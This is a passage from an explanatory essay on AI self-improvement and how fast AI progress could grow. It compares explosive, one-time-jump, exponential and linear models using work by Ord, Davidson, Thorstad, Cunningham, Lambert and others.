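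The explosive series in the opening comparison of the five shapes (1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024) has no asymptote either. Its yearly multiple doubles each year, so its proportional growth rate rises forever, but A never becomes infinite.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to log A, because they benefit slightly from one another's findings. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to powers above 1 because he thought a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge. Ord considers it a narrow possibility, since duplicated effort or rising difficulty could easily make growth slower. If equations of this type were the only argument for growth between exponential and hyperbolic, he would regard such growth as little more than a footnote.

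### Generation time

Ord's larger objection to the usual equation is that it treats feedback as instantaneous, so even the smallest improvement in A speeds up research at once. Real improvements come in steps, because a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a better model before that model can help with the next one.

Under the equation dA/dt = A², with time in years and A starting at 1, A has a vertical asymptote at the end of the first year. If improvements instead come in yearly steps, each adding A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is far faster than exponential, but it has no asymptote, because only a finite number of steps happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of steps however much each one adds, and of steps that get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

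An asymptote requires the generation time, the time one pass around the loop takes, to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many passes fit into a finite period. If the passes take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, though very slowly, so only finitely many passes happen before any given date. If they take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years.

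Ord states this as a theorem. When progress comes in steps, A has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up without bound. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many gains can happen before any given date. If the total gain is finite, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many generations. When both conditions hold, infinitely many generations happen before a certain date, and their gains raise A past every level.

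These examples all start with A at 1.

| Years for each pass | Change to A on each pass | Total time | Total gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Add A² | Infinite | Infinite | No asymptote, but A exceeds 3 million after 5 years |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … | Multiply by 2^A | Infinite | Infinite | No asymptote, but A has 620 digits after 2.1 years |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | Add 1 | 2 years | Infinite | Asymptote at 2 years |
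| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | Add 1, then ½, then ¼, … | 2 years | 2 | A levels off at 3 |

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the second row, A grows extremely fast but still has no asymptote, because the generation times shrink slightly too slowly. Good's argument overlooked the case in the last row.

The third row shows that an asymptote can mean little in practice. Adding 1 on each pass is enough to produce one, but A is only 10 a day before the asymptote and 26 a second before it. Almost all of the growth happens in a final instant too short for any physical process to follow.

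In work from 1999 and 2003 that Ord describes, the roboticist Hans Moravec found the same boundary in models of computer design. Suppose the first generation of computers takes two years to design. If the nth generation works n times as fast, a thousand generations take about 15 years and there is no asymptote. If it works n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take 3.3 years.

Doubling time can shrink even when generation time stays fixed. In the first row, each generation takes a year, but A soon grows more than a thousandfold per generation, so its average doubling time falls towards zero. A shrinking doubling time is evidence that growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't prove that the curve has a vertical asymptote.

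### What this changes for forecasts

The theorem undermines any forecast that extends an accelerating trend to a date at which capability becomes infinite. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the usual equation, this growth would have to be hyperbolic. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in the first year and remain finite at every later date.

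As with lasting acceleration, no stretch of data can settle whether a process has an asymptote. Ord considers a measured value of p above 1 to be limited evidence for an explosion. Measurements of capability are also noisy, and the behaviour of these models changes sharply near the boundary. Ord therefore wants to know how quickly and how far laboratories can reduce the generation time, and suggests that governments might require them to report this.

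Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The shortest loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it, would probably soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Loops that involve training a new model offer larger gains but take longer.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and doubles with each pass, and that the first pass takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. With no lower limit on the length of a pass, A reaches a vertical asymptote at two years. If every pass must take at least a month, A is only 32 at two years, but it then doubles every month and exceeds 130,000 by the end of the third year. The one-month minimum removes the asymptote but does little to make this future manageable.

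Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course. The growth rate rises while AI systems shorten the generation time. Once that time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and the rate eventually drops as A nears a ceiling. Someone who saw only the exponential periods before and after the rise would describe the episode as a one-time jump in pace. If each pass adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, growth settles into a straight line.

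Another reason not to read too much into an asymptote in A is that much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not produce great ability in fields where nobody can score the answers cleanly.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimates

The asymptote itself is not a realistic forecast, so it is more useful to ask how much progress an explosion would deliver before it slowed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate this for a loop that runs only through software. Their simulation begins when AI can fully automate AI research and holds the stock of chips constant. It has three main inputs.

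One input is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software progresses when such AI is first put to work. The model uses a range from 2 to 32 times the recent pace. Another is the returns to research, which range from 0.4 to 3.6 to cover both slowing and accelerating progress. The last is the distance to the ceiling, the point where software can't improve further. This ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting level, a gain of between a million and ten quadrillion times. As software approaches the ceiling, the returns to research fall and progress slows.

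Running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges gives a probability of about 60% that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than twelve months, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten years into the same period. A year of progress here means overall progress at recent rates, which came from both software and growing computing power.

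The 60% is not itself a probability of explosive growth. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent progress to software, so to get three years of overall progress in one year from software alone, software progress must be six times as fast. An initial speed-up of six or more would be enough if it held steady for the year. Ten years of progress in one requires software progress to be twenty times as fast. Fewer of the initial speed-ups in their range are that large, so this result depends more on further acceleration.

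All three inputs are partly guesswork, especially the ceiling. Its estimate is based on asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then having others review the answers. In a reply to comments on the article, one author agreed it was fair to say that the real uncertainty about the ceiling is far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A range that widened in both directions would also include more cases in which software reaches the ceiling early.

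### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that explosive growth could last long enough to matter. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. On the usual account, this requires hyperbolic growth, or at least very fast exponential growth, over a long range, which Thorstad calls a strong assumption. In one model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

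Thorstad uses world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and exponential or even hyperbolic curves described it well for much of that time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the population infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

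Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down in the same way, one of which is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that even a modest decline of this sort becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. But Jones's equation already allows for rising difficulty, and the decline in drug research doesn't show whether that difficulty would outpace the growth of research effort in AI.

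Another of Thorstad's reasons is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The evidence comes from a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. For chess and Go, at least, the linear result depends on the scale used, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and thought nobody had yet done so. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a candidate, though a narrow one.

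Thorstad is more convincing on extrapolation. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relationship will hold after many rounds of improvement. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics.

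The main reply is Ord's argument that a hyperbola is a successful model if it fits better than equally simple curves over a substantial range of capability, even if that range lasts only a short time and the curve later stops fitting. In the worked example with p at 1.5, a curve that stopped fitting 39 days before its asymptote would already have described a thousandfold gain. The population curve failed after a much smaller increase, but we can't infer from that where a curve for AI would fail.

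In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two. They agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They note that friction in finite systems usually bends such curves into an S-shape long before the asymptote, but add that the automation of AI research has only just begun and nobody knows at what point friction will set in.

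In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from the strong version that Thorstad attacks. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

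In online discussion of the paper, commenters disagreed about whether twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. One critic argued that copies of a single system would share the same blind spots, so a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would produce groupthink. The reply was that a company hiring more people has to settle for weaker candidates, while every copy of an excellent researcher is excellent, and copies can retrain and develop new ideas. The two sides largely agreed about the first few copies but disagreed about very large numbers of them, on which an explosion would depend.

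### What stops an explosion

Training time is likely to limit the pace of progress. When algorithms become more efficient, a laboratory can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in less time. Suppose that efficiency rises a hundredfold and the laboratory splits the gain equally between better models and faster training. A training run that used to take three months would then take nine days and use ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would keep shortening the generation time, a possibility that Eth and Davidson have explored. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that no redesign can reduce. Progress could still be very fast after that, but shorter training runs would no longer accelerate it.

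Physical limits affect hardware most directly. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them together risks overheating, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity all take time, and Thorstad finds it implausible that they could all become thousands of times faster overnight. An explosion in software alone can avoid these delays for a while by using existing chips, although a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow it. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, in which case progress would pause until someone developed another kind of hardware.

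The ceiling on efficiency limits how high A can rise, but progress may stop well below that limit. Ord notes that the best possible neural network may be much less capable than some other design using the same computing power, and that missing training data could leave a very intelligent system without certain skills. A system might also become so large and complicated that attempts to improve it further fail long before it is optimal.

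How far the explosive phase runs depends on how the ceiling takes effect. A simple way to represent a ceiling at level K is to multiply the rate of progress by 1 − A/K:

dA/dt = kA^p (1 − A/K)

The proportional growth rate then keeps rising until A reaches (p − 1)/p of the ceiling. If p is 1.5 and the ceiling is ten billion times the starting level, progress accelerates until A has grown about 3.3 billion-fold, less than two doublings below the ceiling. If the returns to research instead start at 1.5 and fall by the same amount with every tenfold gain, reaching zero at the same ceiling, they drop below 1 after A has grown only about 2,000-fold, and progress begins to slow.

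## A one-time jump

An explosion requires strong feedback through many doublings of A. If the feedback is weaker or soon runs out, AI's work on AI can still cause a single jump. The jump is in the level of capability when AI works through a limited stock of improvements, and in the pace of progress when AI makes part of the research process much faster and the remaining part limits any further speedup.

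### Growth spurts

Training a model involves many algorithms, and AI is unlikely to improve them all equally. Cunningham and colleagues think this will probably cause "growth spurts", periods of fast progress that end when the parts AI hasn't improved limit further progress.

In their simplest case, training needs two processes whose computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency follows from

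1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose both start at 2. Each process then uses half a unit of computing, so the total is one unit and A is 1. AI now improves only the second process.

| A2 | Cost of the second process | Total cost | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 1.78 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first doubling of A2 raises A by 33%, but the third doubling raises it by only 11%. Even perfecting the second process only doubles A, because the first still takes half a unit. The feedback may be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration early in the spurt, but it weakens as less of each gain in A2 passes through to A.

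People would meanwhile keep improving the first process. If they double A1 every year and AI raises A2 sixteenfold a year, A grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second and just over twofold in the third. A ends up twice as high as on the sustained path, which puts it one year ahead, but it grows no faster than before.

For example, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel, a small program that carries out a core operation on a chip, by 23%. According to the company's 2025 announcement, which METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes, this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

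A spurt can also end because the part being improved reaches its own limit. A kernel that runs at 50% of its maximum possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

The size of a spurt therefore depends on what AI is good at improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently. They expect smaller boosts in designing new architectures, where checking an idea takes far more.

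### The apple-picking model

A similar limit can apply within a single algorithm, if AI agents can find some kinds of improvement but not others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot picking apples. It works quickly and cheaply but can't reach above a certain height, while a person works slowly and can reach the whole tree. Their equation, with different letters, is

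improvements remaining = q e^(−hP − gG) + (1 − q) e^(−hP)

Here q is the share of improvements that agents can find, P and G are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and h and g are the rates at which that spending yields improvements. The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose people working alone would find 63% of all the improvements for $1 million, and agents can reach 60% of the improvements but find them ten times as fast per dollar. The laboratory does best to spend its first $260,000 on agents, which find 56% of the improvements. People would have needed about $810,000 to find as many. Another $260,000 spent on agents would find only 4% more of the improvements, so the laboratory goes back to paying people.

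Human work then brings the same proportional returns as before. If the quantity remaining is the compute needed for training, and A is its inverse, the agents have raised the level of A 2.25-fold without changing its later growth rate.

Models based on Jones's equation can't produce this result, because they describe the state of knowledge with a single number. In the apple-picking model, an agent can improve one algorithm much more than another that is equally efficient. It makes the most progress on an algorithm that only people have worked on. The first run may achieve as much as a week of human work, but a second run won't add another week's worth of progress.

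Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, such a run was worth between a week and a month of professional work. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11%. Many of these were adjustments to numerical settings. Karpathy said that the gains were real but that the work wasn't yet novel research.

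METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) looked for the same pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people achieve as much as an agent, and above which they achieve more. In the example above it is about $920,000. For the speedrun, METR estimated that people need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, then had several models try to improve on a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were statistical noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, but METR's estimated horizons were at most about $3,000.

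Experiments made up most of the cost of these runs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, but a cheaper one would probably not have raised the maximum gain by much. Companies have since released stronger models, so the dollar figures are out of date, but the apple-picking model predicts this pattern of quick gains followed by a plateau.

A stronger model can find improvements that its predecessor could not, so each generation may bring a jump of its own. Whether these jumps add up to an acceleration depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current model's ability. If each generation's gain in ability is 80% of the previous one, the gains add up to only five times the first, which amounts to one larger jump. If there are enough improvements for each gain to exceed the last, progress accelerates without human help.

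AI can quickly become able to solve much harder problems, at least where answers are easy to check. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as solving the easiest open problems and thought the next big advance in the models might make a few more solvable. By August 2026, AI had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.

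Overall progress may look smooth even if each generation of models brings a separate jump, because labs release new models every few months and human discoveries keep opening up easy improvements for agents to find.

### Automating part of the work

So far the agents have worked alone. AI can also take over some of the tasks within a human research project, which changes the pace of progress. Amdahl's law gives the size of the change. If AI does a share s of the work m times as fast, then

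research speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the research work. If it does that part ten times as fast as people did, research as a whole runs 3.6 times as fast. If it does that part a hundred times as fast, research runs 4.8 times as fast. Even if that part becomes instantaneous, research runs only five times as fast, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before.

For this reason, a large gain in one activity can have a modest effect overall. If writing code had taken half of all research time at Anthropic, the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output would have made research there only about 1.8 times as fast.

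Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's model relaxes this assumption. With 80% of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the model limits research to 25 times its original speed, compared with five times under Amdahl's law.

Once the automated part of the work is nearly instantaneous, a later generation of AI can speed up research much further only by shrinking the part that remains. Under Amdahl's law, going from 80% to 90% automation raises the maximum speedup from 5 times to 10 times, and 95% raises it to 20 times. The 2025 forecast *AI 2027* predicts that AI research will run 5 times as fast with AI that surpasses the best human programmers, 25 times as fast with AI that surpasses the best human researchers, and 250 times as fast with superintelligent AI researchers. To reach these speedups, at most 20%, 4% and 0.4%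 of the original work, respectively, can still run at its original speed. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay named for this problem, predicts that progress will take substantially longer.

AI can shrink the remaining work without automating it. For example, if a model is better at choosing experiments, a laboratory can reach the same result with fewer of them, even if each one takes as long as before.

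The jump becomes an acceleration if this shrinking continues. Suppose the supply of people and chips keeps growing as it did before onset, when A doubled every year. If each doubling of A halves the remaining work, successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the remaining work can't fall below 20% of the original, perhaps because people must approve important decisions or training runs can't get any shorter, doublings eventually settle at 2.4 months each, five times the original pace. If the supply of people and chips stops growing, acceleration also requires the remaining work to shrink fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, as the elasticity condition states.

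### How suddenly a jump could happen

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough research note, examines the transition from human-driven to AI-driven progress. It defines this transition as starting when 1% more AI labour speeds up progress a tenth as much as 1% more human labour does, and ending when it speeds up progress nine tenths as much. The transition could take from months to decades, depending partly on the delays in each feedback loop.

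| Loop | Main delay | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model, less for fine-tuning | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and produce a stock of chips | 2 to 4 times with AI that designs chips 100 times as fast as people |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | Probably the smallest of the three |

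The software figures are very speculative. They are large because a laboratory with a few hundred software researchers could quickly gain the equivalent of millions, but the time needed for experiments and training would limit what they achieved. The chip technology figures come from interviews about chip design.

Automation would also be gradual within each loop. Forethought expects it to go fastest where tasks are similar and short, and plenty of data about them is online. Software research comes closest. Chip design is also virtual, but its tasks are more varied and there is less data. Chip production is mostly physical, so AI developers would have to collect much of the data in factories.

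Some possible hardware gains are one-time jumps. Forethought's interviewees thought a perfect design for a graphics processor, the main type of AI chip, might deliver 10 to 100 times as much computing per dollar. Achieving this within two years would make hardware progress 4 to 14 times as fast for that period, but the design could not improve after that. A company can also devote a larger share of its existing chips to training. Going from a quarter to all of them quadruples the number used for training, but any further growth requires more chips.

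Forethought expects the software loop to start first. If it quickly produced very capable AI, that AI could automate chip design and production much more suddenly than these delays suggest, and could shorten some of the delays. The jump in software could then lead to a jump in hardware.

### How a jump looks in data

On a logarithmic chart of exponential growth, a jump in level shifts the straight line upwards without changing its slope, while a jump in pace makes the line steeper. On the three measures where Epoch AI found a break, reasoning models brought both a one-off rise in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves also fitted those measures well, so the data can't rule out continued acceleration.

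A gradual jump is even harder to recognise. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the original research work each year for two years, at an even rate, and then no more. If the automated work is instantaneous, research speed after t years is 1/(1 − 0.4t) times its starting value until the end of the second year. This curve is a hyperbola, and someone who extended it would expect infinite speed after two and a half years, when automation would have reached 100%.

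| Year | Work automated by the end of the year | Research speed at the end of the year | Doublings of A during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.7 times | 1.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 5 times | 2.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 5 times | 5 |
| 4 | 80% | 5 times | 5 |

Each equal step in automation speeds up research more than the last, because it removes a larger fraction of the remaining work. The number of doublings per year rises again in year 3, even though research stopped accelerating at the end of year 2. The figures don't show that this was a one-time jump in pace until year 4. Records of how much work people still do would show it sooner.

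Shifting resources can produce a similar pattern, whether or not AI does any of the research. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's benchmark results, found that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It linked the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

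The average growth rate of a group can also rise when no member is growing faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined rate rose because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total, and it would level off at about tenfold if Anthropic kept growing at that pace.

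## Sustained and linear progress

AI can do a growing share of research without changing the pace of progress. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the research effort that AI adds may only offset this added difficulty.

### The steady-state relation

In the long run, Jones's equation makes the growth rate of A equal to the returns to research times the growth rate of research effort. Progress tends to return to this steady state. If g_A is the growth rate of A and g_R is the growth rate of research effort, then g_A itself changes at the proportional rate

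λ g_R − β g_A

If A grows faster than the steady rate, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than effort, so growth slows again. If A grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth picks up.

Once AI takes part in research, Cunningham and colleagues count three inputs to research effort: human researchers, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. They average the three growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending, which assumes that laboratories spend their money where it is most productive. Algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and experimental computing had each been roughly tripling every year, so Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. This calculation leaves out growth in AI labour, which was probably small in 2024, when the efficiency estimate was made. The omission matters more now. OpenAI reported in July 2026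 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

In the worked example, suppose that λ and β are both 1. Before onset, the laboratory spends half its research budget on people and half on chips for experiments. Both double every year, and so does A. Hiring then slows to 41% a year, which is half a doubling, while the supply of chips keeps doubling. AI takes over some of the work, and the budget settles at 40% for people, 40% for experiments and 20% for AI labour. AI labour quadruples every year, because there are twice as many chips and each can run twice as many AI researchers. In doublings per year, research effort grows by

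0.4 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

A therefore keeps doubling every year. The table gives the yearly multiple for each input and the multiple at which A settles.

| Case | People | Chips | AI labour | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 2 | 2 | none | 2 |
| Hiring slows, no AI labour | 1.41 | 2 | none | 1.68 |
| Hiring slows, AI labour | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hiring keeps up, AI labour | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

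In the third row, growth would have fallen from 100% to 68% a year without AI, but someone who tracked only A would not see this effect. In the last row, the same AI labour produces a jump in pace.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, suggests that self-improvement might only keep AI progress going at its existing pace a bit longer. It compares this to extreme ultraviolet lithography, an exotic way of printing smaller circuits that did the same for computer chips. The essay's view that AI could do little AI research is out of date, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that view.

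### Moore's law as a precedent

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a useful precedent because engineers use chips to design better chips. The design software needs a lot of computing power, and better chips run it faster. This feedback loop operated for decades without runaway acceleration.

Keeping up the steady pace took much more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up research spending at about forty chip and equipment companies and dividing it by the wages of skilled workers (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017, working paper). Other ways of counting the industry's research gave increases between 8-fold and 26-fold from 1971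 to 2014.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates β for chips at about 0.2, taking λ as 1. With these values, Jones's equation roughly implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown by a factor of about 1,000 by 2014, instead of 3 million. By then, the number would have been doubling every eight years.

However, a β of 0.2 means the returns to research were about 5, which is very high. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β above 3, so the returns were below a third. Chip progress stayed steady because research effort grew by only about 15% each time transistor numbers doubled. If research effort had doubled each time too, p would have been 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, and progress would have been explosive.

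AI research could come much closer to that one-for-one response, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Moore's law therefore shows that progress can stay steady when a technology helps improve itself but people still do most of the research. It is weaker evidence about what happens when AI does most of the research.

Genewein and colleagues argue that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many at the same cost after little more than a year. They therefore think rising difficulty may be only a minor friction, though AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments. But in the worked example, where effort must double every year, a single 18-fold increase covers only about four years of rising difficulty.

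### Is exponential growth a coincidence?

A common objection to forecasts of sustained progress is that exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Cunningham and colleagues call this case, between slowing and accelerating growth, a "knife-edge". If p is 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so after a thousandfold gain doublings take twice as long as at the start. If p is 1.1, they take half as long after the same gain.

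The objection holds only when outside inputs are fixed. If people and chips keep growing at constant rates, any value of p below 1 leads to steady exponential growth. When λ is 1, the rate is

growth rate of A = growth in research effort from outside inputs / (1 − p)

In the third row of the table, people contribute 0.4 × ½ = 0.2 of a doubling. Chips contribute 0.6, because they support both experiments and AI labour, which brings the total to 0.8. AI labour makes up 20% of effort, so p is 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2, and A grows by 0.8/(1 − 0.2) = 1 doubling a year. If something disturbs this growth rate, about half the deviation disappears within 15 months.

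Economists find the same pattern in whole economies. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a model in which long-run growth depends on population growth, while saving more or devoting more resources to research mainly raises the level of output. The model can also produce cycles, in which new ideas become so hard to find that knowledge declines until innovation gets easier again. Such cycles seem less likely in AI because laboratories rarely lose an algorithm they have found.

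The reply explains why exponential growth is ordinary, but not why the rate should be the same as before. In the example, A keeps doubling only because hiring slows by the right amount. If AI labour's share of effort then rose to 40%, with people and experiments at 30% each, A would grow 2.7-fold a year. Growth close to the old rate is plausible for a while, but an exact match would be a coincidence. No steady rate exists once p reaches 1.

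If nothing outside the loop is growing, steady exponential growth again requires one exact parameter value. The course notes *CS 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement* describe a model in which AI capability and computing power grow only through each other. The result depends on c, the percentage increase in the growth of computing power when AI capability rises by 1%. Capability grows as a power of time if c is below 1, exponentially if it is exactly 1, and explosively if it is above 1. The case for a steady pace therefore depends on some input, such as staff or investors' money, growing for reasons other than better AI.

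### Linear gains from exponential inputs

A can grow linearly if λ and β are both 1 and a fixed human team does the research, so research effort stays constant. If effort instead doubled every year, A would eventually double every year too.

The other way requires difficulty to rise much faster. Suppose each additional unit of A takes twice as much research as the one before. A laboratory that doubles its research effort every year then gains one unit of A a year. No constant value of β produces this result, because under the steady-state relation exponential growth in effort always leads to exponential growth in A.

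Genewein and colleagues discuss the same problem at a later step, where effective compute turns into capability. They estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give roughly tenfold growth in effective compute. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, capability grows linearly, by one such gain a year. They think anything in between is also possible, so capability might go from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 while effective compute goes from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

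Medicine is a historical example of linear progress. Bloom and colleagues note that US life expectancy at birth has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Medical research grew much faster. Between 1968 and 2011, the yearly number of publications on heart disease rose about fivefold, and the number reporting clinical trials rose 24-fold.

But this example also depends on the choice of scale. In their formula, the years of life gained depend on the percentage fall in the death rate. So if life expectancy rises by roughly the same amount each decade, the death rate is falling by a similar percentage each decade, which is exponential progress.

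Genewein and colleagues also suggest a specific cause of linear progress, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not work out general relativity. If further progress requires new concepts, AI may have to test them against the physical world. Chemical reactions and biological experiments take time however fast the AI thinks. They call the result a "linear slowdown", which could limit AI progress to the pace of experimental science.

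A fixed number of experiments a year gives linear progress only if each one adds the same absolute amount to capability. If each adds the same percentage, growth is exponential. This limit on experiments would also matter less for improvements to algorithms, because laboratories can test most of them entirely on computers.

### Lambert's argument for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the best-known recent case for linear progress in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published in the newsletter Interconnects in March 2026. Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development and expects momentous changes within a few years. But an intelligence explosion would also require each improvement to bring a larger one, with no loss of efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent this and expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

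Part of the friction arises because AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, attracted great excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed researchers' jobs.

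Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, since copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

The remaining friction is organisational. People decide which projects get computing power, and companies are unlikely to let AI systems spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision.

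Readers of Interconnects asked whether these frictions are permanent or temporary. One suggested that much AI research might be split into easily checked tasks that large numbers of agents could work on with little friction. In reply to another comment, someone wrote that models are still very poor at devising useful new training data. The organisational friction looks the least permanent, because companies can change their rules quickly if competition rewards it.

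Lambert doesn't say what measure "linear" refers to. If it means that A grows linearly, A's annual growth rate would fall from 100% in the first year to 25% in the fourth. The frictions don't imply such a slowdown, because they limit how much AI adds to research effort, and people and chips could still keep A growing exponentially. Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. This could cause a steeper slowdown, but Lambert doesn't estimate how strong the effect is.

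Lambert expects companies to keep scaling up training compute massively, so the most natural reading of Lambert's view is that models will improve in roughly equal steps, as on the ECI, which would be sustained progress in A. On this reading, Lambert disagrees with those who expect an explosion, but not with those who expect the present trend to continue.

### Telling the shapes apart

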